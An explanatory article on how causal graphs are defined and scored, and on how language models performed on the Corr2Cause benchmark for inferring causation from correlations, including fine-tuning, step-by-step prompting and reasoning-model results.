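# How accurately language models build and reason over causal graphs

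## What is a causal graph, and how is a model's graph scored?

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first is a direct cause of the second. Epidemiologists, economists and biologists draw these graphs to record what they believe about a system before they analyse data from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces the idea to the American biologist and statistician Sewall Wright in the 1920s, and names two later books as especially influential, one by Judea Pearl and one by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now produce a causal graph in seconds from a list of variable names or a page of text. Judging whether that graph is right requires some vocabulary and a way to measure how much two graphs differ.

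### What an arrow means

An arrow in a causal graph is a prediction about an experiment. If the graph contains X→Y and an experimenter holds every other variable in it fixed, forcing X to vary will make Y vary, but forcing Y to vary will not affect X (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019, *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*). Each missing arrow is also a prediction that could be wrong, namely that no such direct influence exists, so drawing few arrows is not a cautious choice.

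Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables are in the graph. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a gas grill, the knob sets the gas level, the gas level and the igniter together set the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. The flame is a direct cause of the meat cooking. The knob is an indirect cause because it acts through the gas level and the flame, which are called mediators. Removing gas level from the graph makes the knob a direct cause of the flame, although the grill itself hasn't changed. So if a language model draws an arrow from knob to flame, the arrow is wrong when the reference graph includes gas level but correct when it doesn't. Unless stated otherwise, causal graphs here are directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), which means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point.

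A common cause, or confounder, affects two other variables and so makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Smoking, for example, confounds the relationship between coffee and lung cancer. In *Coffee Consumption and Lung Cancer Risk*, Narita, Saito and colleagues (2018) followed about 87,000 Japanese adults for an average of 17 years. After adjustment for age and area only, men who drank five or more cups a day developed lung cancer at 1.88 times the rate of men who drank no coffee. But 76.9% of these heavy coffee drinkers smoked, compared with 43.4% of the men who drank no coffee. Adjusting for smoking lowered the ratio to 1.14, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.55, which is consistent with no difference.

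In the reverse arrangement, two variables both cause a third, which is called a common effect or collider. *Causal Inference Sequence Part II*, an online tutorial, retells a thought experiment of Pearl's in which a sprinkler and rain both wet the grass. Suppose the sprinkler runs on half of all days, rain falls on half of all days, and the two are independent. Over all days, knowing whether the sprinkler ran doesn't help predict rain. On days when the grass is wet, however, it must have rained if the sprinkler was off, while the chance of rain is still one half if the sprinkler was on. Looking only at days with wet grass therefore creates a correlation between two unrelated things.

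This is easy to do by accident. In *Healthcare utilization is a collider*, Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues (2023) invent 10,000 patient records in which gout and rheumatoid arthritis are unrelated: people with gout have arthritis exactly as often as people without it (a risk ratio of 1.0). Both diseases lead people to visit the rheumatology clinic. Among the clinic's 1,427 patients, the risk ratio drops to 0.11, and a careless analyst would conclude that gout protects against arthritis. Looking only at clinic patients holds a common effect of the two diseases fixed, which produces a false correlation. Only the direction of the arrows distinguishes this from holding a common cause fixed, which removes one.

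### Which graphs correlations can tell apart

The rule for reading independencies off a graph has the name d-separation. Take two variables and trace every path between them, ignoring which way the arrows point. Then choose a set of variables to hold fixed. The set blocks a path in either of two ways:

- it contains a variable on the path that is not a common effect there, that is, a mediator or a common cause;
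- the path runs through a common effect, and the set contains neither that common effect nor anything further downstream of it.

If the set blocks every path, the graph implies that the two variables are independent once the set is fixed. For three variables with B in the middle, the rule gives this:

| Graph | A and C, nothing fixed | A and C, B fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A→B→C (chain) | correlate | independent |
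| A←B←C (reversed chain) | correlate | independent |
| A←B→C (common cause) | correlate | independent |
| A→B←C (common effect) | independent | correlate |

The top three rows are identical, so no amount of data on correlations can distinguish those graphs. In a graph without loops, the joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's direct causes. The product is P(A)·P(B|A)·P(C|B) for the chain and P(B)·P(A|B)·P(C|B) for the common cause. These are equal because P(A)·P(B|A) and P(B)·P(A|B) both equal P(A,B). The reversed chain also gives the same product, so each of the three graphs could generate the others' data equally well. The product for the common effect is P(A)·P(C)·P(B|A,C), which can't be rearranged into the others.

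An equivalence class is the set of all graphs that imply the same independencies. The chain, the reversed chain and the common cause form one class, and the common effect is alone in its own. Joffe, Gambhir and colleagues (2012), in *Causal diagrams in systems epidemiology*, stress that graphs in the same class can describe very different causal relationships. Changing A changes C in the chain, changing C changes A in the reversed chain, and neither happens in the common cause. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, describe a simple test for larger graphs. Two graphs are equivalent if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same common effects, counting only those whose two causes have no arrow between them. Jin and colleagues counted 5,984 possible graphs on six unlabelled variables, which fall into 2,207 classes.

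Choosing one graph from a class requires information beyond correlation, and time order is often enough. A theorem of Pearl's, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows that the probabilities determine a single graph if the analyst knows which variables come earlier and a few technical conditions hold. A language model might be able to add this kind of knowledge to a statistical procedure, because its training text contains a great deal about what usually precedes what.

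Inferring a graph, or even a class of graphs, from correlations requires two assumptions. The first is that no hidden variable causes two of the variables in the graph. Without this assumption, a variable can look like a common effect when it isn't one. Suppose one hidden variable causes A and B, another causes B and C, and no arrows connect A, B and C. A and C are then independent until someone fixes B, as in the bottom row of the table, even though neither A nor C affects B.

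The other assumption, faithfulness, is that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and none from coincidence. Suppose that raising X by one unit raises Y by 2, each unit of Y raises Z by 3, and the same change in X also lowers Z directly by 6. The two effects cancel, so X and Z look unrelated even though X affects Z by both routes. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved that in linear systems, the parameter values that produce such exact cancellation make up a zero share of the possibilities. This result is less reassuring for systems designed to cancel effects. A good thermostat keeps the indoor temperature steady through a cold night, so someone who took the temperature records at face value would conclude that the weather outside has no effect on the house.

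### What the tests ask for

Tests of language models use causal graphs for different purposes, and a good result on one kind of test is weak evidence that a model will do well on the others.

In many tests, the model has to draw a graph, either from its knowledge of named variables or from a passage of text. A typical question would be which arrows connect smoking, coffee and lung cancer. Human experts mostly draw graphs this way too, and Weiskopf and colleagues insist that researchers derive the graph from knowledge and draw it before the study starts.

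Some tests use abstract variables so that a model can't answer by recalling facts it has read, such as that smoking causes cancer. In Corr2Cause, built by Jin and colleagues, a problem might state that A correlates with B, that B correlates with C and that A is independent of C given B, and then ask whether it follows that A causes B. It does not, because the same pattern could arise if C causes B and B causes A, or if B causes both A and C. Each problem also specifies a "closed system" with no hidden variables, an assumption that real data seldom meet.

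In the remaining tests, the question includes the graph, and the model has to draw a conclusion from it, such as which variables an analyst should hold fixed to estimate the effect of coffee on cancer. Glymour and colleagues treat this as a different class of problem from finding the graph. Answering the question requires d-separation but no knowledge of medicine.

### Scoring a drawn graph

Testers score a model's graph by comparing it with a reference graph that they take to be true. For example, the reference graph might contain two arrows, smoking→coffee and smoking→lung cancer.

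The arrow from smoking to coffee has reasonable support. In *Heavier smoking increases coffee consumption*, Bjørngaard, Nordestgaard and colleagues (2017) studied a genetic variant that makes smokers smoke more, in three cohorts totaling about 250,000 people. People inherit such variants roughly at random, so comparing carriers with non-carriers comes close to an experiment. Each copy of the variant was associated with 0.16 extra cups of coffee a day among current smokers, but made no clear difference among people who had never smoked. Variants that increase coffee drinking had no clear link with smoking.

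The case for leaving out an arrow from coffee to lung cancer is weaker. Jabbari, Salari-Moghaddam and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review and dose–response meta-analysis of prospective cohort studies*, pooled 14 cohorts and still found a risk ratio of 1.26 in the studies that adjusted for smoking. Imperfect measurement of smoking could explain that, and Narita and colleagues favour this kind of explanation for the association that remained in their own data, but it remains an assumption. Reference graphs for real subjects often rely on such assumptions, so a model can lose marks for including an arrow that later research shows to be correct.

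Now take two imaginary answers. Model 1 draws smoking→lung cancer and coffee→lung cancer. Model 2 draws smoking→coffee and lung cancer→smoking.

Precision is the share of a model's arrows that are in the reference graph, and recall is the share of the reference graph's arrows that the model drew. Each model drew two arrows and got one right, and the reference graph also has two arrows, so precision and recall are both 1/2 for each model. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is also 1/2 for each model.

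The structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of arrows that someone would have to add, remove or reverse to turn the model's graph into the reference. Lower is better. Model 1 has one false arrow (coffee→lung cancer) and one missing arrow (smoking→coffee), so its SHD is 2. Model 2 needs one reversal, so its SHD is 1. SHD usually counts a reversal as one change, but *A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal Graphs* (2023) counts only additions and removals. A reversal then counts as two changes, and the models tie again.

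| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows drawn | smoking→cancer, coffee→cancer | smoking→coffee, cancer→smoking |
| Precision, recall, F1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| SHD, reversal counts once | 2 | 1 |
| SHD, reversal counts twice | 2 | 2 |
| Coffee causes cancer? | yes | no |
| Smoking causes cancer? | yes | no |
| Same equivalence class as the reference? | no | yes |

Only Model 1's graph makes coffee a cause of cancer, so it would mislead someone deciding whether to give up coffee. Model 2's graph would mislead someone deciding whether to give up smoking, because it reverses the arrow from smoking to cancer, the best-established arrow in the diagram. Each graph gives the right answer to the other question, and both have the same F1. Neither F1 nor SHD reflects this difference, because both count arrows regardless of which ones matter to the reader's question.

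Only Model 1's mistake can be detected from correlations among the three variables. Its graph makes lung cancer a common effect of smoking and coffee, which implies that smoking and coffee drinking are independent. The Japanese figures (76.9% smokers against 43.4%) rule that out. Model 2's graph is the chain lung cancer→smoking→coffee, which belongs to the same equivalence class as the reference, so correlations can't distinguish the two. The only objection to it is that people generally take up smoking long before they develop a tumour. Scoring rules tend to ignore this difference between the mistakes. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026), for instance, scores arrows strictly against the reference and gives no credit for a graph in the right class.

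Precision and recall were equal in this example, but they can differ widely for real models. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) reports scores for a range of models, averaged over five ways of wording the prompt. On one of its benchmark graphs, the small model Ministral-8B had a recall of 0.800 and a precision of 0.220, so it found most of the true arrows, but nearly four in five of the arrows it drew were false. Another small model, Phi-4-Mini, had a recall of 0.275 and a precision of 0.356 on the same graph, so it missed most of the true arrows. Their F1 scores were 0.344 and 0.305. Phi-4-Mini's graph would be harder to correct than Ministral-8B's, because the person checking it would mostly have to think of missing arrows instead of deleting false ones.

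SHD has its own bias, towards graphs with few arrows. If the reference has three arrows and a model draws all three plus four false ones, its SHD is 4, while an empty graph gets a better score of 3. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) warns of this bias when the true graph is sparse. In the coffee example, an empty graph scores 2, the same as Model 1.

F1 scores from different papers may not measure the same thing either. *Large Language Models for Causal Relations Extraction in Social Media* (2026) computes a single F1 over variables and arrows together, which makes sense there because the model also has to find the variables in the text. Model 1 was given its three variables, so that formula would count them as correct and raise its score from 0.5 to 0.8 for the same graph.

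*Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (Peters and Bühlmann, 2013) proposes scoring a graph by the conclusions drawn from it. SID counts the ordered pairs of variables for which an analyst who trusted the drawn graph would compute the wrong effect. The analyst estimates each variable's effect by holding its direct causes in the drawn graph fixed. The paper gives a five-variable example with two flawed graphs, each with a structural Hamming distance (SHD) of 1. The graph with an extra arrow leads to no errors among the 20 possible effects, while the graph with a reversed arrow leads to eight.

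On this measure, Model 1 gets two effects wrong (coffee on cancer and coffee on smoking), and Model 2 gets three wrong (smoking on cancer, cancer on smoking and cancer on coffee). Both of Model 1's errors come from the missing arrow from smoking to coffee. Because its graph has no arrow into coffee, the analyst holds nothing fixed and takes the raw ratio of 1.88 as the effect of coffee. If the graph included the missing arrow, the analyst would adjust for smoking, arrive at about 1.14, and get every effect right, even with the false arrow from coffee to cancer still in place. Peters and Bühlmann prove more generally that, with enough data, a graph containing all the true arrows leads to no wrong effects, however many false arrows it also contains. The false arrow would still mislead someone who only looks at the graph.

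## Can models tell when correlations justify a causal claim?

Most correlations don't justify any particular causal claim, but some combinations of correlations do. Corr2Cause, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023, tests whether language models can tell when they do. This skill matters because text mentions many more correlations than established causes, so a model that had it could work out causal relationships that nobody has written down. Otherwise, the model can only fill in a causal graph by recalling what people have written about the variables or by guessing.

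### How Jin and colleagues built the test

A program generated all the problems, so the correct answers follow from the theory of causal graphs and don't depend on anyone's opinion about a real subject. It worked in five steps:

1. It listed every distinct causal graph on two to six variables, counting two graphs as the same if they differ only in which letter stands for which variable. This gave 6,325 graphs.
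2. It used d-separation to find which variables are independent in each graph, and given which others.
3. It grouped the graphs into 2,376 equivalence classes.
4. For each class, it wrote out the correlations and independencies in English and paired this list with six causal claims about every pair of variables.
5. It marked a claim "valid" if the claim holds in every graph of the class, and "invalid" otherwise.

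The six claims about a pair A and B are that A directly causes B, B directly causes A, A indirectly causes B, B indirectly causes A, the two have a common cause, and the two have a common effect. Six variables form 15 pairs, so each six-variable class produces 90 claims. There are 207,972 items across all graph sizes, and about 95% of them have six variables.

Jin and colleagues set aside 1,162 items for the test and 1,076 for development, which left 205,734 for training. They capped the number of test items from each graph size, but 1,036 of the 1,162 still have five or six variables. These problems are long, with the list of correlations for six variables averaging about 435 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 32 for two.

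### Two items worked through

In the first item, A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B. The claim is that A directly causes C.

Jin and colleagues based the test on the PC algorithm, a standard procedure that solves this item quickly. The algorithm starts by joining every pair of variables with an undirected line. It then removes the line between any two variables that are independent, either outright or when some of the others are held fixed. Here it removes the line between A and B, which leaves A–C–B. Since A and B are independent without holding C fixed, C must be a common effect of both. The only graph that fits is A→C←B, so the claim is valid.

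The second item is the familiar case: A and C are independent given B, and the claim is that A directly causes B. The algorithm removes the line between A and C, leaving A–B–C. Because it had to hold B fixed this time, B isn't a common effect, and the three equivalent graphs remain.

| Claim | A→B→C | A←B←C | A←B→C | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A directly causes B | true | false | false | invalid |
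| B directly causes A | false | true | true | invalid |
| A causes C indirectly | true | false | false | invalid |
| C causes A indirectly | false | true | false | invalid |
| A and C have a common cause | false | false | true | invalid |
| A and C have a common effect | false | false | false | invalid |

The claim that B directly causes A is invalid because it holds in only two of the three graphs. The last claim in the table is also invalid, but it is false in all three. "Invalid" therefore covers both claims the correlations leave open and claims they rule out. A model earns the same credit for rejecting either kind, so its score doesn't show whether it can distinguish them.

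With more than three variables, the algorithm needs one more step. Suppose the first item had a fourth variable, D, which correlates with A, B and C but is independent of A and of B given C. The algorithm finds A→C←B as before, plus a line between C and D. If D caused C, A and D would be separate causes of C and would not correlate. They do correlate, so the arrow must run from C to D. "C directly causes D" is therefore valid, even though D is not a common direct effect of two variables.

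In both examples, the correlations establish the directions of arrows because two variables have a common effect and no arrow between them. Without such a common effect, the correlations can't establish the direction of any arrow. This is why none of the two-variable claims is valid, and only three of the 90 three-variable claims are. All three come from the first item's list: A directly causes C, B directly causes C, and A and B have a common effect. The share of valid claims rises to 7.5% with four variables, 13.0% with five and 18.9% with six, because larger graphs can contain more of these common effects.

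### How models scored in 2023

Jin and colleagues tested seventeen models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, then among the strongest available. Several others were much smaller models, such as BART and RoBERTa, that had been trained on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The general-purpose models had to answer each item with only "yes" or "no".

As with arrows, precision is the share of the claims a model accepts that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct claims that it accepts. All figures are percentages.

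| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART MNLI | 33.38 | 31.59 | 35.38 | 78.50 |
| GPT-4 | 29.08 | 20.92 | 47.66 | 64.60 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 26.43 | 15.23 | 100.00 | 15.23 |
| RoBERTa MNLI | 22.79 | 34.73 | 16.96 | 82.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 21.69 | 17.79 | 27.78 | 69.46 |
| GPT-3 Ada | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 84.77 |

Accuracy is a poor measure on this test because the correct answer is "invalid" for 84.77% of the items. GPT-3 Ada answered "invalid" every time and so scored higher than GPT-4, which got only 64.60% right. Jin and colleagues therefore use F1 as their main measure, which gives a score of zero for always answering "invalid".

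But a model can also raise its F1 score without any reasoning, by accepting every claim. GPT-3 Curie did this and scored 26.43, less than three points below GPT-4. Jin and colleagues compare the models with uniform random guessing, which scored 20.38 in their run (a fair coin would average about 23), but accepting everything is a harder baseline to beat. BART MNLI, a far smaller model than GPT-4, had the best F1 score of the seventeen models.

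GPT-4's precision of 20.92% means that about four in five of the claims it accepted did not follow from the correlations. The published percentages fit the first version of the test set, which had 2,246 items. *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, 2024) uses the same version and reports that 15.23% of the items, or 342, are valid. These figures imply that GPT-4 accepted 779 claims, of which 163 were valid, and rejected the other 179 valid claims. A "yes" from GPT-4 therefore raised the chance that a claim was valid only slightly, from about 15% to 21%.

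*Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) concludes from these results that making models larger isn't enough for this task. BART's lead over GPT-4 partly supports this, but results from models dating from 2023 or earlier can't establish what newer models can do.

### Which claims GPT-4 accepted

GPT-4 wrongly accepted some of the six kinds of claim more often than others. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Jin and colleagues give for each kind.

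| Kind of claim | Items | Valid | Accepted by GPT-4 | Accepted and valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | 750 | 123 | 0 | 0 |
| Indirect cause | 750 | 61 | 130 | 27 |
| Common cause | 373 | 37 | 321 | 37 |
| Common effect | 373 | 121 | 328 | 99 |

GPT-4 rejected all 750 claims of direct causation, including the 123 that were valid. It would have been wrong about the first item above. It accepted 87% of the claims that two variables share a common cause or a common effect, and claims of this kind made up 513 of the 616 invalid claims it accepted.

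GPT-4 avoided the common mistake of reading a correlation as a direct cause. It seems to have overextended the textbook warning, as if correlation never shows causation and a common cause is always the likely explanation. That interpretation is speculative, and it doesn't explain why GPT-4 accepted common effects just as readily. On this evidence, someone using GPT-4 to interpret correlations can't take its refusal to infer a direct cause as a sign that the inference is unsound, because it refused every time.

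Some of the 616 wrong acceptances may be defensible. Jin and colleagues count a variable as a common cause only if it directly causes both of the others. If W causes A directly and B through a mediator, many analysts would still call W a common cause, but the test would not. The test also excludes direct causes from its indirect claims, so if A causes B both directly and through a mediator, it labels "A causes something else which causes B" false, even though the sentence is literally true. The prompt didn't explain either rule. It is unclear how many of GPT-4's errors depend on these definitions, but they can't explain its errors on direct causes, which the test defines in the usual way.

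GPT-4's answers also depended on phrasing. The test expresses indirect causation as either "A causes something else which causes B" or "B is a cause for A, but not a direct one", which describe the same relationship with the letters swapped. GPT-4 accepted 32 of 375 claims in the first form and 98 of 375 in the second, although slightly fewer claims in the second form were valid.

### What fine-tuning taught the models

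Jin and colleagues took twelve existing models and trained them further on Corr2Cause's training items, a process called fine-tuning. The models' scores rose sharply. The best model, RoBERTa-Large MNLI, reached an F1 of 94.74, a precision of 92.24 and a recall of 97.37. On its own, that result would suggest that even a fairly small model can learn to infer causation from correlation.

To check, Jin and colleagues changed the test items in two ways that kept every correct answer the same. First, they reworded the claims, so that "A directly causes B" became "A directly affects B", and the indirect claims became "A influences B through some mediator(s)". Separately, they kept the original wording but renamed the variables from the end of the alphabet, so A became Z, B became Y and so on. They didn't retrain the models between tests.

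| Fine-tuned model | F1, original items | F1, claims reworded | F1, variables renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.74 | 55.45 | 67.87 |
| RoBERTa-Base MNLI | 94.27 | 57.42 | 62.83 |
| BERT-Large MNLI | 90.19 | 67.24 | 52.04 |
| BERT-Base MNLI | 89.88 | 65.56 | 31.50 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.52 | 65.01 | 46.96 |

All twelve models scored lower on both tests than on the original items. RoBERTa-Large MNLI had the highest score on the original items but the lowest after the rewording. BERT-Base MNLI fell by 58 points when the letters changed, to within about five points of the score it would get by accepting every claim. The PC algorithm gives the same answer whatever the variables are called, so these models had not learned to apply it.

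The models probably learned, in part, which phrases tend to go with which label. Jin and colleagues searched the data for the phrases of up to four words that best predict the answer. The ten strongest all come from the two templates for indirect causes, and all ten predict "invalid". They include "a cause for", "a direct one" and "for D but". Only 61 of the 750 indirect claims in the test (8%) were valid, compared with 32% of the claims about common effects. A model can therefore do well on indirect claims by recognising the phrase and answering "invalid", without using the list of correlations.

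The pattern of errors fits this explanation. After the renaming, RoBERTa-Large MNLI kept an F1 above 70 on direct causes, common causes and common effects, but its F1 on the two forms of indirect claim fell from 93.94 to 45.45 and from 96.55 to 29.41. Almost all of this drop was in recall. The model accepted 17 indirect claims, 15 of them correctly, and missed the other 46 valid ones. The renaming changed the letters but left phrases such as "a cause for" in place, so a model that could no longer rely on the letters may have fallen back on the phrases and answered "no".

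The fine-tuned models had still learned more than to match phrases to labels. An F1 of 67.87 on renamed variables is far above the 26.43 that a model gets by accepting every claim, and phrase matching alone could hardly have produced it. The training data were narrow, with six letters and one fixed template for each kind of claim, so nothing in them taught a model that the letters don't matter. Training on varied names and wordings might have produced a more reliable skill. But the experiment does show that a model can score an F1 of about 95 on the original items using a method that fails when "causes" becomes "affects".

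Jin and colleagues considered the original items a fair test for models that had never seen the dataset, and they advised testing fine-tuned models on versions with renamed variables and reworded claims as well. The items have been public since 2023, so they may be in a recent model's training data. A high score from such a model is more convincing if it holds up on the altered versions.

### Limits of the test

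Corr2Cause tests logic under ideal conditions, most importantly that no hidden variables exist. Jin and colleagues illustrate the first worked item with a story, written by GPT-4, in which eating junk food and watching television each correlate with obesity but not with each other. The story's conclusion is that junk food directly affects obesity. This doesn't follow, because the story omits the sentence saying that the three variables form a closed system, and hidden common causes could produce the same pattern. A model that correctly rejected the story's conclusion would therefore be wrong according to the label.

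In a second story from the paper, ice cream sales correlate with swimming pool attendance, and the story does describe the two variables as a closed system. GPT-4 correctly concludes that ice cream sales needn't affect attendance, but it explains this by suggesting that hot weather might increase both, which the closed system rules out. The correct reason is that attendance might affect sales. An answer of "no" would still have earned full credit. More than four in five items have "no" as the right answer, so a test that checks only the answer gives a lot of credit for faulty reasoning.

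The lists of correlations are also cleaner than real data. Each one states exactly which variables are independent, whereas an analyst has to judge from a limited sample whether a weak correlation is real. The graphs have at most six variables, fewer than many research diagrams. Because the variables are abstract letters, the results also don't show how well a model combines logic with background knowledge, as it must with real variables. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 200 stories with named variables, but the answer is "valid" for fewer than 2% of them, so they barely test whether a model recognises a sound inference.

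The first version of the dataset contained almost every claim twice, because "A directly causes B" appeared once as a claim about A's effects and again as a claim about B's causes. Jin and colleagues removed the duplicates, which halved the dataset from over 400,000 items to 207,972, and they expected little or no change in the scores. The test set also shrank by nearly half, from 2,246 items to 1,162, so most of its duplicated claims must have had both copies in the test set. Few test items therefore had a copy in the training data, and such leakage can't explain much of the fine-tuned models' success.

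Jin and colleagues probably chose the test items in blocks, with many claims about the same list of correlations, because drawing individual claims at random would rarely have put both copies of a claim in the test set. A six-variable list produces 90 claims and a five-variable list produces 60, so the 1,036 largest items may come from only about fifteen lists. Sgouritsa and colleagues also report that all the four-variable items in the first version of the test set are invalid, which would be very unlikely in a random draw from a pool where 7.5% are valid. A model that misreads a single list could get dozens of items wrong, so small differences in F1, such as the four points between BART and GPT-4, mean little.

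Finally, GPT-4 had to answer only "yes" or "no", which left it no room to work through a problem that takes several steps. Jin and colleagues tried a richer prompt on GPT-3.5, with two solved examples and an instruction to think step by step. F1 rose from 21.69 to 25.44, but precision fell from 17.79 to 17.29, so the gain came entirely from accepting more claims. Accepting every claim would still have scored higher. Sgouritsa and colleagues did better with a more detailed prompt that split the PC algorithm into eight smaller questions. It raised the F1 of Google's PaLM 2 to 64, from 30 with ordinary worked examples.

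## Do reasoning models and step-by-step prompts remove the failure?

A program that runs the PC algorithm would answer every Corr2Cause item correctly, because each item supplies a complete and error-free list of independencies. GPT-4 had the same information in 2023 but failed to carry out this known procedure, reaching an F1 of only 29. Since then, researchers have written prompts that lead a model through the algorithm step by step, and companies have released reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Combining the two has raised F1 to about 84 on graphs of up to six variables. There is little evidence that models do as well when the variables are renamed or the graphs are larger.

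### The algorithm on a four-variable example

*Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) divides the PC algorithm into four stages. Suppose A, B, C and D all correlate with one another, and the only independence is between B and C given A.

1. **Remove lines.** The algorithm starts with a line between every pair of variables, which makes six. A single independence statement is enough to remove a line, so B–C goes and the other five stay.
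2. **Find common effects.** B and C now have no line between them, but both have lines to A and to D. Fixing A made B and C independent, so A can't be their common effect. D played no part in making them independent, so D must be one: B→D←C.
3. **Orient the rest.** The lines A–B, A–C and A–D still have no direction. Suppose D caused A. Since B causes D, an arrow from A to B would close a loop, so B would have to cause A, and by the same argument C would have to cause A. That would make A a common effect of B and C, which stage 2 excluded. The arrow must therefore run from A to D. No such argument settles A–B or A–C.
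4. **Test the claim in every remaining graph.** The two undirected lines allow four combinations of directions, and one of them makes A a common effect of B and C. Three graphs remain, and a claim is valid only if it holds in all of them.

All three graphs contain A→D, B→D and C→D. They differ in the other two arrows:

| Claim | A→B, A→C | B→A, A→C | C→A, A→B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A directly causes D | true | true | true | valid |
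| B and C have a common effect | true | true | true | valid |
| A directly causes B | true | false | true | invalid |
| B and C have a common cause | true | false | false | invalid |

Early mistakes in this procedure cause later ones. A model that overlooks the one independence statement keeps all six lines. It then finds no common effects, can't give any line a direction, and rejects every claim, including the valid ones. A model that removes the B–C line but mistakes A for a common effect will accept that B directly causes A, which doesn't follow.

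### Prompts that spell out the steps

PC-SubQ, the prompting method of Sgouritsa and colleagues, splits the PC algorithm into eight fixed subquestions. Four deal with finding common effects, which the designers considered the most complicated step. The prompt gives solved examples before each subquestion, up to four for most and eleven for the last, which tests the claim. The model sees its earlier answers but not the reasoning behind them, so it can concentrate on the current step. Each item takes sixteen calls to the model, two per subquestion.

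PC-SubQ gave the highest F1 in all five models that Sgouritsa and colleagues tried, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to Gemini Ultra 1.0 and are all old by now. PaLM 2 scored 64, but Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar point out that most of the five models stayed below 50. One of the rival prompts simply told the model to apply the PC algorithm, and it did worse than PC-SubQ in every model, so naming the procedure was evidently not enough for these models.

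With PC-SubQ, PaLM 2 was close to 100% accurate on problems with up to four variables, and less accurate with five or six. The results for two and four variables are weak evidence, because that version of the test has no valid claims for problems of those sizes. PaLM 2 did somewhat better on direct causes than on indirect ones, whereas GPT-4 had rejected every claim of a direct cause.

As Sgouritsa and colleagues describe it, PC-SubQ also simplifies the third stage. It directs a line only where the opposite direction would immediately create a new common effect, and it has no rule about loops. In the example above, a model that followed all eight subquestions perfectly would leave A–D undirected and reject the valid claim that A directly causes D. This gap may explain part of the drop on larger graphs, though we can't tell how much from the published scores.

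*Structured Thinking Matters* tries a lighter method. The model first writes the problem as a graph in a fixed format, then receives that graph back and answers yes or no. The graph records which variables correlate and which are independent, but not the direction of any arrow. This helps the model organise the list of correlations, but it still has to find the common effects and direct the arrows itself.

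This raised the F1 of Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, from 32.71 to 48.26, but raised that of the older Qwen2.5-32B only from 19.51 to 24.71. The percentages for Qwen3 imply that it accepted 193 claims without the graph, 61 of them valid, and 309 with the graph, 118 of them valid. About half of the additional claims it accepted were valid, compared with about 15% of all claims, so the model had become better at telling valid claims from invalid ones. But it also accepted more invalid claims, and its total number of wrong answers hardly changed (251 without the graph, 253 with it).

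*Structured Thinking Matters* also compares three ways of writing an undirected line, using the much smaller Qwen3-4B. F1 ranged from 32.1 for a plain dash to 36.2 for a pair of opposing arrows. The recall figures are consistent with the model finding 30 of 67 valid claims with the dash and 34 with the arrows. A difference of four claims is too small to show that one notation is better.

### Reasoning models, with one prompt and with four

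Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar tested OpenAI's o3-mini and two versions of DeepSeek-R1, the full model and a 70-billion-parameter one derived from Meta's Llama 3.3. They gave each model the items in two ways. In the first, a single prompt listed the four stages of the PC algorithm and asked whether the claim was true or false. In the second, each stage had its own prompt, and a small program checked the format of each answer before passing it to the next stage.

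| Model | Prompts | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | one | 66.28 | 70.19 | 62.78 |
| o3-mini | four | 83.83 | 90.91 | 77.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | one | 64.57 | 53.33 | 81.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | four | 79.83 | 73.40 | 87.65 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B version | one | 48.56 | 33.76 | 86.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B version | four | 65.33 | 55.88 | 78.62 |

With four prompts, more than nine in ten of the claims that o3-mini accepted were valid, compared with about one in five for GPT-4 in 2023. This improvement came without any training on Corr2Cause items.

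Of the two leading models, o3-mini more often misses valid causal claims, while DeepSeek-R1 more often accepts claims that the correlations don't support. The percentages imply that o3-mini, with four prompts, missed 40 valid claims and wrongly accepted 14, and that DeepSeek-R1 missed about 21 and wrongly accepted about 54.

It's less clear how much of the improvement since GPT-4 comes from the models. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar attribute the increase from 29 to 66 to the reasoning models, but the prompt also changed. GPT-4 received only the question and had to reply "yes" or "no", whereas o3-mini received a summary of the algorithm and an instruction to reason step by step. The comparison doesn't include a test of o3-mini with only the question. In *Structured Thinking Matters*, Qwen3-32B received only the question and scored 32.71. This suggests that the prompt matters a lot even for a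 reasoning model, although Qwen3-32B may be weaker than o3-mini.

The four-prompt version also raised o3-mini's average use from about 4,000 tokens per item to 11,000, and DeepSeek-R1's from 8,000 to over 25,000. Kadziolka (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, a master's thesis with the same main title as the paper, reports hundreds of adjustments to the prompts. Similar prompts written with less tuning will probably score lower.

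### Would the gains survive renaming?

The fine-tuned models of 2023 failed when the variables were renamed and the claims reworded, so any new method should be tested with the same changes. None of these three methods has been fully tested this way.

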